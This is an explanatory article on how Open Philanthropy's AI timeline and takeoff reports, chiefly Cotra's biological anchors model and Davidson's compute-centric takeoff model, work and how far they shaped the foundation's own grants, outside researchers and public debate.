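# How Open Philanthropy's AI forecast reports influenced other donors, researchers, governments and AI companies

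## What did the reports say, and what would count as influence?

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It funds work on farm animal welfare, pandemic preparedness, global health and other causes. Since about 2015 it has also funded AI safety, meaning research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Between 2020 and 2023 its staff wrote several long reports on when AI might transform the world and how suddenly. The two best known are Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, which people in the field call "biological anchors" or "Bio Anchors", and Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff. Many people outside the foundation have read them or, more often, read about them, but it is harder to find out what those readers then did differently.

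The foundation's views matter partly because of its size. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), put its wealth at $20 billion and guessed that it supplied most of the money in AI safety. The largest AI grant it recommended in 2018 was a five-year grant to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In the next two years it supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, research groups working on the safety of advanced AI, and its own fellowship programme. Across all causes, it recommended more than $200 million of grants in each of those years.

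### Worldview investigations

To choose between causes such as chicken welfare, pandemics and AI, Open Philanthropy had to take positions on questions that its grantees could not settle for it. *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder who then ran the foundation, announced a research programme for such questions, called "worldview investigations". Staff would identify debatable views that affected the choice of causes, study the arguments on both sides, and write up the results so that outsiders could understand and criticise them. His example of such a view was that transformative AI had a nontrivial chance of arriving by 2036. He said it would be a major benefit if the foundation changed its mind, or if it "caused people who currently disagree to change theirs". Changing outsiders' minds was therefore a stated aim before any of the AI reports existed,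 though Karnofsky presented it as one possible result of open scrutiny and set no target for it.

The work went slowly. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* explains that the questions cut across several fields and didn't fit the methods of any, so each analyst had to learn several literatures without becoming expert in any of them. The team dropped all its AI questions except whether there was a strong case that transformative AI could plausibly arrive within a couple of decades. A year later, Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* listed three public reports on that question, including Cotra's draft.

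"Transformative AI" is the foundation's own term. The 2016 post *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* used it for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term defines AI by its effects, whatever form the software takes and whether or not it can do everything a person can. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, Cotra quantified the transition as economic growth becoming ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

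### Biological anchors: when do the two lines cross?

Cotra's draft runs to more than 200 pages, but its argument has a simple shape. Training a transformative model takes some amount of computation, or "compute", which researchers count in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. That required amount falls over time as people find better algorithms. The amount that a developer can afford rises over time as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Transformative AI becomes feasible in the year when the falling line meets the rising one:

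*compute required with 2020 algorithms ÷ algorithmic gain since 2020 ≤ FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the training run*

Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, so Cotra spread probability over a very wide range of amounts. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then roughly the total probability she gave to amounts that would be affordable by that year.

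To get the range she used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it took to produce one. The starting point is the brain's speed. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith had estimated it in a separate report, with a central figure of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The reasoning, as Cotra gave it to Filan, is that a synapse does perhaps one to ten operations when it fires and fires about once a second. Neurons are a thousand times scarcer than synapses, so whatever happens inside them changes the total only if it costs a thousand times more. Cotra then assumed that a transformative model would have to be about ten times larger than the brain, since human designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones. (A camera has fewer megapixels than an eye and costs more to make.)

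To estimate how much computation training would take, one needs to know both the brain's speed and how long the "training" lasted. Cotra could find no single right way to interpret the length of training in this analogy, so she used six interpretations, called "anchors", and gave each a weight. The figures below follow *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022), an illustrated summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in machine learning.

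| Anchor | What stands in for the training run | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A roughly brain-sized model that learns from tasks of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks of days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
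| Genome | A model with the brain's speed but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Every nervous system since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the anchors imply | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. Cotra raised this estimate by several factors of ten and still gave it little weight, because machine-learning systems had always needed far more practice than people to learn the same task, and because somebody would probably have succeeded already if a million dollars' worth of compute were enough. Under the evolution anchor, at the other end of the range, engineers would have to repeat the whole search that natural selection carried out. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time over roughly a billion years,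 each computing on average as fast as a nematode worm.

The three neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They estimate training computation by multiplying the model's computation per second of experience by the seconds of experience in one data point, and then by the number of data points, which grows with the size of the model. The seconds per data point are called the "horizon length", which is how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether it did well. A language model learns something from each word it predicts, while a program that plays StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game before the result is known. An animal under natural selection gets one data point per life. Training takes a thousand times more computation if the horizon is a thousand times longer, and this one unknown spreads the three anchors over five orders of magnitude.

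In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Karnofsky wrote that technical reviewers found Cotra's assumptions about horizon length the most contentious part of the analysis. Some thought her horizons were much too long. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence can write an essay one sentence at a time, without being trained on a million whole essays. If the important tasks break down like this, the short-horizon anchor is about right and the forecast dates are earlier.

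The final distribution for required compute spans about 22 orders of magnitude. Most of the objections Cotra received concerned her weights for the six anchors, which she called the most subjective part. She told Filan that weighting the anchors equally left the median much the same but considerably changed the probabilities for the next five or ten years. This is a problem for anyone who used the report to argue that AI might come soon, because the near-term probabilities depend most on her personal judgement.

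Three trends then close the gap. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the required compute every two to three years, more slowly than in image recognition, where one study had found a 44-fold gain between 2012 and 2018. She also assumed that the price of compute halves every two and a half years until it has fallen by six orders of magnitude, and that spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. At these rates the gap shrinks by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year: 0.12 from algorithms, 0.12 from prices and 0.15 from spending. PaLM's training compute was ten orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor, a gap that would take about 25 years to close from 2022. This rough calculation leaves out the full model's ceilings and its rapid rise in spending before 2025, but it shows why the model's central estimate is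 near mid-century.

The model's median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting false precision. It gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra recalled in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) that her figure for 2036, the date in Karnofsky's original example, was roughly 15%. Karnofsky's lay summary gives more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2055, and Davidson later cited a median of 2053, so the same forecast circulates with at least four different medians. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), judged a date in the 2050s no longer plausible.

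Cotra thought the model was too aggressive for the next few years, because regulation or a shortage of training data could cause delays. She also thought it was too conservative for the distant future, because over many decades people would probably find cheaper routes to transformative AI than scaling up the methods of 2020.

### The takeoff model: how long from 20% to 100%?

Cotra's framework does not model AI speeding up AI research before training transformative AI becomes affordable. Davidson thought that AI able to do a fifth of people's mental work would already be speeding up this research, so he rebuilt the framework to include the effect. His post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* introduced the draft in January 2023, and Open Philanthropy published the report in June.

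In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would find doing so profitable and could do it within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might account for 5%, while at 50% the world would already be changing drastically. He estimates that 20% corresponds to about $10 trillion a year of extra world output.

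Distance and speed are both in "effective compute", the compute used in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms:

*effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent*

Effective compute is the product of the three factors, so its yearly growth in orders of magnitude is the sum of their growth rates. The length of takeoff in years is the gap in effective compute between the two milestones, divided by that yearly growth.

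Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, work this out for three cases. Over the previous decade effective compute had grown by about one order of magnitude a year, with 0.5 from spending, 0.1 from cheaper chips and 0.4 from algorithms. During takeoff he expected the contribution from spending to fall to 0.3 as budgets and chip supplies ran into limits. He expected AI's help with research to raise the contribution from chips to 0.2 and from algorithms to 0.8, for a total of 1.3. In the median case the gap is 3.5 orders of magnitude, so takeoff lasts about three years (3.5 ÷ 1.3 = 2.7). In the aggressive case the gap is one order of magnitude and compute grows by two a year, so takeoff lasts six months. In the conservative case the gap is eight orders of magnitude and compute grows by half an order a year, so takeoff lasts 16 years. The longest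 takeoff is 32 times the shortest because the gap is eight times as large and growth is a quarter as fast.

Davidson acknowledged that the evidence on the gap is thin. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about five extra IQ points. If that relation is extrapolated very far ("heroically", in his word), a brain ten times larger would gain about 120 points. That would be enough to cross the whole gap, which would put the gap in training compute at only about two orders of magnitude. Language models suggest a larger gap, because they looked set to master some benchmarks with one ten-thousandth of the compute needed for others, and real jobs vary more than benchmarks do. AI's lopsided strengths, such as memory and tirelessness, might also let it take over a fifth of all tasks while it was still far from able to do the rest. Davidson's best guess in the published report was four orders of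 magnitude, with anything from one to eight plausible.

Suppose AI takes over a share *x* of research tasks. The human researchers move to the remaining tasks, and output per task rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − *x*), which is 1.25 when *x* is 20% and 2 when it is 50%. Running many more AI workers than there were people raises output further, but the tasks that AI cannot do limit the total gain. In a simplified version of the model, with Davidson's best guess for the strength of that bottleneck, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *x*)³, which is about 2 when *x* is 20% and 8 when it is 50%. Better AI therefore speeds up AI research, and in the simulations this shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

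Without any automation, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude at half an order a year takes eight years. Davidson's full simulation included automation and modelled investment more carefully, and his best-guess inputs gave about five years. When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges many times, the median fell to three years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The simulation also gave a median date of 2043 for full automation, ten years earlier than Cotra's, although it used her distribution for required compute. It leaves out shortages of training data and delays in putting AI to use, and it assumes that capabilities improve smoothly.

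Takeoff speed affects different decisions than the arrival date does. According to Part 1 of Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, a fast takeoff gives people fewer warnings before AI becomes dangerous, leaves safety researchers less time with systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and makes it easier for a single company or country to pull ahead. Someone who accepts Davidson's three-year estimate might hurry to prepare laws or safety tests even if they expect full automation to be decades away.

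Three other reports accompany the two main ones. In his report on power-seeking AI, Carlsmith examines whether people will build highly capable AI systems that seek power over humans, and whether this could end in catastrophe. Davidson wrote the other two. In his report on explosive growth, he finds it plausible that AI able to replace most workers could raise economic growth in rich countries about tenfold by 2100. His "semi-informative priors" report sets aside the technical details of AI and uses the record of other ambitious research efforts to estimate when it will arrive. Open Philanthropy later put two of these three reports on a reading list about AI timelines, alongside the two main reports. The foundation says it has no institutional view, so the list does not represent one.

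### From a mention to a changed decision

When Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* to the forum LessWrong in September 2020, she asked readers not to share its key charts on social media because the numbers were still changing. Its argument spread anyway, largely through posts, podcasts and summaries that reached people who had not opened the report. By 2022 Epoch AI thought it likely that the draft had strongly influenced many AI safety researchers, and also likely that few people had read it in full. Influence is hard to trace when so many people learn of an argument second-hand. The evidence of influence falls into five kinds, which vary greatly in strength.

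The weakest evidence of influence is a mention. Well over a hundred posts and comments link to Cotra's LessWrong post, but that count overstates its influence. They include newsletters that list everything new and a review of methods in genetic engineering, and several appear twice because their authors posted them on two forums. Attendance at a talk is equally weak evidence. *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), from the AI governance research centre GovAI, records that the centre hosted a talk by Davidson in March 2023. Some people interested in AI policy therefore heard the argument, but the event is not evidence of whether anyone believed it.

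A citation for a specific claim is better evidence of influence. An author who cites a report for the claim that required compute spans 22 orders of magnitude, or that takeoff may last three years, has seen its content and found it worth relying on. But many citations make no difference to the author's conclusion, which rests on other grounds or would have been the same with any respectable forecast.

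When someone builds a report into a model, we can test how much the model depends on it by changing the borrowed part and seeing whether the answer changes. With Cotra's distribution centred on 10³⁶ FLOP, Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at about 25%, and with a centre near 10³¹ it rose to about 40%. People can borrow from a report without agreeing with all of it. One LessWrong reviewer called Cotra's report the best thing ever written on AI timelines and wanted every forecast to start from her framework, but argued that her compute estimates were substantially too high. The borrowing also may not be independent of Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI wrote the code for Davidson's model and built a public website for it, as its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, and Open Philanthropy's *Epoch AI Worldview Investigations* records a grant of $188,558 to Epoch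 for work under that heading. A model can also be used for years without affecting how anyone spends money or where they work.

If a donor says she gave to AI safety because of Cotra's forecast, her statement links the report to a decision that can be examined. But people are often unreliable about their own motives. They often had several reasons and remember the one that sounds most rigorous, and anyone who hopes for a grant has cause to praise the funder's research. Vaguer statements are even weaker evidence. Epoch AI, for example, wrote that the report's results had, "anecdotally", already informed work in AI governance, but it named no person or decision.

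The strongest evidence of influence shows that a decision would have gone the other way without the reports. Examples include a plan that someone wrote before reading a report and reversed soon afterwards, a rule that would have set a smaller budget if the forecast date had been later, or a comparison with similar people who never came across the argument. Only this kind of evidence bears directly on the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the reports not been published. Such evidence is scarce, so most judgements about the reports have to rest on several weaker pieces of evidence that support the same conclusion.

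The ordering reflects how much one can infer, not the size of the effect. A well-documented change of mind may involve only one small donation, and a large effect may leave hardly any trace if it happened through private conversations.

Imagining the world without the reports also takes care, because people were already writing about advanced AI. Karnofsky had argued in 2016 for at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil had been comparing computers with brains since the 1990s. The timing makes the reports' influence even harder to isolate. Cotra worked on her draft between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Davidson's post came out two months after ChatGPT, so someone who began to worry about AI in early 2023 had almost certainly seen ChatGPT, whether or not they had read the post.

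A report can also matter to a reader's decisions without visibly changing them. Cotra told Filan that the question was "both decision relevant and persuasion relevant". She said that if she had found no plausible story for transformative AI within 30 years, the foundation would have talked less about AI and put more into slow, broad work such as programmes for high-school students. But the foundation had already been betting provisionally on shorter timelines, and her result agreed with that bet, so the report may not have moved any money. An outsider who had made no such bet could have reacted quite differently to it.

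## Did the reports change Open Philanthropy's own giving?

In May 2016, four years before Cotra posted her draft, Karnofsky announced that the risks of advanced AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He considered this estimate moderately robust and was highly confident that even the most thorough investigation would not bring it below 1%. He wrote that without this belief, AI would probably still have been one of the foundation's focus areas, but he would have given it less priority.

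Karnofsky's evidence for the 10% was thin and mostly private. He looked at a 2014 survey in which AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, but he suspected that most respondents had answered off the cuff. He also looked at estimates of when affordable computers would match the brain's processing power, a comparison Cotra later built on, but found them of little help because computers might already have reached that point. He relied most on long conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were early-career AI researchers and close friends of his. He admitted that they were not a representative sample and that he couldn't expect unrecorded conversations to convince many readers. In a companion post, Coefficient Giving's *Potential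 Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he saw "much room for debate" in ranking AI so high, but thought doing so was a risk worth taking.

By early 2018 Open Philanthropy also expected to recommend that at least half of its available capital go to grants judged by their effect on the long-term future of civilisation, a category that includes AI safety and the prevention of severe pandemics. This was the largest decision that favoured AI, and it came before Cotra began digging into the arguments for her report in mid-2019. But the foundation called the plan tentative and expected its investigations to inform it, so a later report could still have changed how the money was divided.

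Karnofsky gave fuller probabilities in 2021 and repeated them four years later in a LessWrong discussion, *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He also gave three ranges and said he would have had trouble understanding a view outside them. Cotra's figures from early 2021 fall within all three.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky, 2021 | Range he found reasonable | Cotra, early 2021 |
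|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10–50% | 12–15% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25–75% | above 50% (median 2055) |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three to 80–90% | 70–80% |

Karnofsky said that these numbers also broadly described his views for several years before 2021. If he remembers correctly, Cotra's report changed his forecast little. His published figure for 2036 was "at least 10%" both before and after her work, but his actual estimate could have doubled without changing that minimum. He also published the 2021 numbers a year after reading her draft, and people often struggle to remember exactly what they believed before reading a long report.

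### Grants aimed at the early dates

Karnofsky repeated these figures in a discussion that began with an accusation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned for many years that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) argued that as late as 2020 the foundation's position centred on Cotra's 30-year median and Carlsmith's estimate of roughly 5% for an AI catastrophe, and that these beliefs controlled its funding. He recalled staff telling him in person that the two reports represented the foundation's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions to start from roughly those premises. He asked for evidence that anyone with shorter timelines or a higher estimate of the risk had directed substantial money before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and said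 that examples of staff merely discussing such views would not count.

Yudkowsky thinks Cotra's report affected the foundation's budget by making its spending less urgent. Most of the people who answered him on this point thought the report's median forecast had little to do with the grants. Yudkowsky also makes a separate claim that the reports did harm.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that a funder's best guess about when AI will arrive is a poor guide to what it funds. He believed many of the staff thought they could do more good if AI came early and was dangerous, so they looked for grants that would help in that case. His impression was that most of the foundation's AI safety money went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described. He thought the AI safety programme would have looked completely different if the staff had simply done what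 was best assuming that AI was more than 30 years away and the risk was below 10%.

Suppose, to take an invented example, that a funder sees a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and expects a grant to do ten times as much good if AI arrives by then as if it arrives later. The early case then accounts for 64% of the grant's expected benefit (0.15 × 10 = 1.5, against 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for the later case). At a probability of 10% the share is 53%, and at 30% it is 81%. The funder would choose grants with the early case in mind at any of these probabilities, so a report that moved its estimate from one to another wouldn't change its giving much. This conclusion depends heavily on the factor of ten. If an early arrival left too little time for a grant to help, the funder should concentrate on the later dates instead.

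A researcher who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence with Open Philanthropy funding gave a similar account, though he accepted more of Yudkowsky's premise. He agreed that "~30 year median timelines" and about a 10% chance of ruin were a fair summary of the foundation's beliefs around 2020, but doubted that these beliefs made much difference to its grants for technical research. He also remembered asking someone at the foundation for their opinion and being frustrated when they wouldn't give it, because they didn't want grantees to adapt their views to the funder's. This is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's memory of staff explaining which premises to argue from, although staff may well have varied in how they treated grantees.

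Karnofsky's reply is the most important, because he oversaw the foundation's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. He wrote that a 10–50% chance by 2036 "felt like plenty to motivate urgent action", and that it was already a big bet compared with what most people believed. He had spent significant time asking what the foundation should fund if AI were ten, five or three years away, and checking that it was doing so. He compared himself to a trader who needs to know whether to buy or sell a stock and how to hedge, and puts much less work into fully forecasting its price.

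By this account, a report could have changed the foundation's urgency only if it put the probability for 2036 below 10% or above 50%, and Cotra's put it at about 15%. Karnofsky also argued that acting on shorter timelines would often have made the grants worse. The people with the shortest timelines mostly wanted more money for alignment research and less for policy, and some wanted the foundation to fund anything that could plausibly absorb money. He said he would not want more of that attitude even if AI were only a year away.

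All of this is testimony, most of it from people with a stake in the foundation's reputation, and they wrote it three years after ChatGPT made short timelines respectable. Shlegeris did cite a document from the time, Karnofsky's 2016 post, but it shows what the foundation believed before the reports. Neither he nor Karnofsky named a grant that a longer forecast would have stopped. Yudkowsky's evidence is also a memory of a conversation. When Shlegeris pressed him, Yudkowsky did not dispute that some grants were aimed at early dates, but argued about whether this excused the foundation.

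William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, wrote in Yudkowsky's thread on the Effective Altruism Forum that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than Cotra's report forecast. He remembered close advisers to the foundation giving timelines of 10 to 20 years in 2017. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, looked up the results of an exercise he had run that year at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Eight people had each drawn a probability curve for the arrival of human-level AI without seeing the others' curves. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. Ord's figures are stronger evidence than most of the discussion because people wrote them down at the time, but they describe the institute, not the foundation. If MacAskill's impression is right, the report's median of 2050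 gave many people around the foundation a reason to hurry less. None of those who replied remembered the foundation slowing down because of it.

The published forecasts may also have differed from what people said in private. One commenter on the LessWrong thread recalled a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people whom the foundation treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that others who heard their views would decide AI was important enough to get involved in without also deciding it was dangerous. This is one anonymous recollection of unnamed speakers, but if it is accurate, the people who set the budget may have learned less from Cotra's draft than the public did.

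### Who wanted the research

In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra said that Karnofsky drove much of her work. He wanted to understand timelines, takeoff speeds and the ways AI might take over, and to have answers to the ten best counterarguments. She thought that under different leaders Open Philanthropy would probably have paid an outside group, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, to do this kind of research.

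Cotra had almost nothing to do with grants at the time. She joined in 2016 and made her first grant in late 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its foundation could no longer pay hundreds of people it had promised money to. Open Philanthropy invited them to apply for emergency funding, and she made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks. She told 80,000 Hours that before then it had always seemed a little odd to write long reports for LessWrong at an organisation whose main product was grants.

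She was outside the grantmaking team, but it looked to her as if most decisions on technical AI safety grants between 2015 and 2022 depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about safety. A forecast of when AI will arrive has no obvious relevance to that judgement. She was explaining why she later wanted to run the programme differently, so she may have made the old method sound looser than it was. But she had nothing to gain by playing down the use of her own report. Her description covers only technical research, and the foundation may have given more weight to when AI would arrive when it chose policy grants.

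Karnofsky later left the foundation. The remaining leaders had more to do and knew less about AI, and Cotra said that their demand for this research "evaporated a little bit". She wrote a long memo arguing that grantmakers should form their own views on each line of safety research, and hoped that her managers would argue with her about it. They were somewhat sceptical but told her she could try it. If the AI budget had depended on new forecasts, Karnofsky's successors would have needed them as much as he did, so their lack of interest suggests that the research mainly served his way of thinking. Another possible explanation is that, because of ChatGPT, everyone at the foundation by then believed that AI deserved a large budget, so the leaders thought the question was settled.

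Even if Karnofsky was the reports' only important reader inside Open Philanthropy, he had a large say in which causes it chose and which grants it made. The foundation had deliberately given him and a few others that influence.

### What the reports were for

Open Philanthropy described budget decisions as the main purpose of this research. In its 2018 plan, it said that each cause's share of the money would depend partly on how confident staff were in the beliefs behind it, and that investigations would help them decide. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session held a few months after she posted her draft, Cotra (2021) said she most wanted to see forecasting work that would help decide how much to prioritise AI over other catastrophic risks. She also found recent research on timelines and takeoff speeds useful for deciding where Open Philanthropy's money should go, though none of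 it had given definitive answers.

In its 2018 plan, the foundation also said it hoped to influence the way many other philanthropists choose causes, and argued that backing only one unusual cause would make this harder. Karnofsky later hoped his worldview investigations would change outsiders' minds too. But in 2016 he had warned that raising the profile of AI risk could lead to crude media coverage and premature regulation, so he had reasons to be wary of a publicity campaign.

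Outsiders who knew the staff mostly saw the reports as reasoning done in public. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in effective altruism, told Yudkowsky he had seen them as sincere attempts to work out what was true and to let others engage with the argument. The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence couldn't remember the foundation doing anything mainly to promote its forecasts. Another commenter speculated that some of the work might have been meant to convince outside sceptics, and perhaps to bring in more billionaires. The evidence that the foundation published the reports mainly to persuade people is weak, though persuasion may still have been their largest effect.

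### The case that they mattered internally

The best argument that the reports changed Open Philanthropy's own giving is that Cotra's research could have reached a different conclusion. In answers she gave in 2021, Cotra described a simpler version of the brain comparison, which Karnofsky and many of the technical advisers had been discussing for years. It made transformative AI look affordable within a couple of decades, and she had found it appealing. When she examined it closely in 2019, she became more sceptical, because the advisers had different amounts of computation in mind, and allowing for long tasks pushed the date back. Reviewers of an early draft then persuaded her to give more weight to shorter tasks, which brought the date forward again.

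Karnofsky's 2016 post suggests he would have lowered AI's priority if the result had been a 2% chance by 2036. The foundation expected to increase its giving for perhaps another decade, so it had good reason to check a belief that rested on private conversations with three friends. Her result agreed with the bet the foundation had already made, but the research could have been worth paying for even if it barely changed the budget.

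Shorter forecasts might have had more effect. In 2021, a questioner suggested to Cotra that moving everyone's median from 2050 to 2032 would make little difference to what people worked on. She answered that it "would make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization", and that staff were working on projects that might convince them of much shorter timelines than hers. Her answer fits Karnofsky's account, since a 2032 median implies a chance of more than 50% by 2036, which is above his range. Guille Costa, an intern at the foundation, had already released a version of Cotra's model that included the possibility that a scaled-up GPT-3 would be enough, which brought the median forward to 2040.

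Davidson's takeoff model also pointed to earlier dates. An engineer who worked on the model said in the LessWrong thread that Davidson had the basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021, and that the report was close to final well before ChatGPT. The foundation's leaders could therefore have acted on the argument for about a year before Davidson posted the report in January 2023. If either report changed the budget, that year is a likely time for the change, but nobody in the discussion pointed to a decision made then.

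The timing of AI also affects how quickly a foundation should spend, because money saved for the 2040s is of little use for AI safety if transformative AI arrives in 2032. When someone asked Cotra what she would do with an extra $10 billion, she said she would save most of it, since she and the foundation expected better opportunities in the medium term. But the foundation had no rule for basing its budget on a forecast date. When another questioner asked whether it divided its money between short and long timelines, Cotra replied that it had no firm divisions beyond its three broad worldviews, which concern the long-term future, people alive today and animals.

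The reports may also have affected giving by influencing the donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, who make the final decision on how much money each group of causes receives. A long report reviewed by outside experts would have given them something to examine besides their advisers' opinions. There is more public evidence, though, of their trust in Karnofsky himself. When Karnofsky moved from running the foundation to working directly on AI in early 2023, Moskovitz wrote that he was excited and "somewhat relieved", praised Karnofsky's knowledge of the field and said such people were urgently needed.

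The donors also had concerns that forecasts could not resolve. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and is a critic of the foundation, discussed them in the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He claimed that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation in 2023 or early 2024, and that this sharply limited what the foundation could fund. The hosts called the episode one-sided, and Open Philanthropy sent them a written response. If Habryka is right, the donors were ruling out some projects while many forecasters were shortening their AI timelines.

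Perhaps the clearest connection between the forecasting work and grants is Cotra's career. She took over the technical safety programme in late 2023, and one of her main concerns was still how people would know that powerful AI was close. She invited proposals for harder and more realistic tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. According to her interview with 80,000 Hours, this led to $25 million of grants, and a companion programme for other evidence about AI's effects gave another $2–3 million. Her years of forecasting clearly shaped these choices. But she got the job because everyone who had run the programme before her had left, and she might have made the same grants if her 2020 report had never been released.

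### The missing records

Several internal records would help to settle the question. One is the share of capital that the foundation planned for AI in each year from 2018 to 2023, with the reasons for any change. Others are the memos in which staff explained the reports to Moskovitz and Tuna, and staff members' forecasts from before and after they read the drafts. A single large grant that staff approved or refused because of a forecast date would be stronger evidence than most of the recollections above.

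The lack of such records in public is only weak evidence that the reports had no effect. In its early years Open Philanthropy planned to publish the grants it turned down and its reasons, and it once published an assessment of its first programme officers' strengths and weaknesses. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy had given up much of this openness even before 2023, and that hostile scrutiny then made it more cautious. The most useful documents might be Karnofsky's plans for what to fund if AI were ten, five or three years away. He worked on these questions from 2016 to 2022, so comparing his plans from before and after September 2020 would show whether Cotra's draft changed them.

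## Did the reports bring researchers into AI safety?

The reports probably did more to change beliefs about AI timelines among people already working on AI risk than to bring new people into the field. Clear cases of influence outside the foundation, such as a physicist leaving physics for AI safety after reading Cotra's forecast in 2020, are hard to find. Most people encountered the argument in someone else's shortened version, and none of the surveys that asked people what drew them to the field can isolate the effect of one report. Most of those who do name a report as an influence were already working on AI risk.

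### How the argument reached people

In 2021 Karnofsky wrote a series called "The Most Important Century" on his blog, Cold Takes. He argued that AI could speed up science and technology so much that a future most people think is thousands of years away might arrive within decades. In four of the posts he condensed hundreds of pages of technical reports, and the one on biological anchors took about 21 minutes to read. He also released it as audio.

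Karnofsky conveyed most clearly the claim that transformative AI would probably arrive this century. He wrote that nearly every version of Cotra's comparison gave this a high probability, and put the overall figure for 2100 at about 80%. He also kept many of the caveats. He thought the method's many uncertain estimates counted against it, and that it deserved less trust than climate models, which large numbers of experts had worked on for decades. He listed reasons why the forecast might be too early or too late. In a follow-up post for sceptics, he presented the framework as a way to put bounds on the date rather than pinpoint it.

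He showed a separate curve for each anchor but left out the weights and told readers they didn't need to know what the curves stood for, so they couldn't see how much the near-term probabilities depended on Cotra's personal judgement. He also explained only briefly why a transformative model should need to be ten times the size of a brain. This step relies on the idea that human designs fall short of natural ones by roughly the same amount in very different fields. The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence who defended the report in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* was uneasy about that idea, and the written support he knew of was an eight-page document.

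Karnofsky made the argument easier to picture by comparing AI models with animal brains. He wrote that large models before 2020 were about the size of a honeybee's brain, that GPT-3 was slightly smaller than a mouse's, and that a model 100 to 1,000 times larger would be within range of a human's. Readers could remember this comparison without following the calculations. It may have persuaded more people than the probabilities did, although it depends on the same uncertain estimates of what a brain computes.

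In October 2021 Karnofsky presented the argument to a general audience on the podcast of the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein. Klein warned listeners that the episode would get strange and said he had "a lot of trouble believing" some of the predictions. In the New York Times' *Transcript* (2021), Karnofsky argues that the distant future could be radically unfamiliar, that the right kind of AI could bring that future soon, and that this kind of AI is "more likely than not this century".

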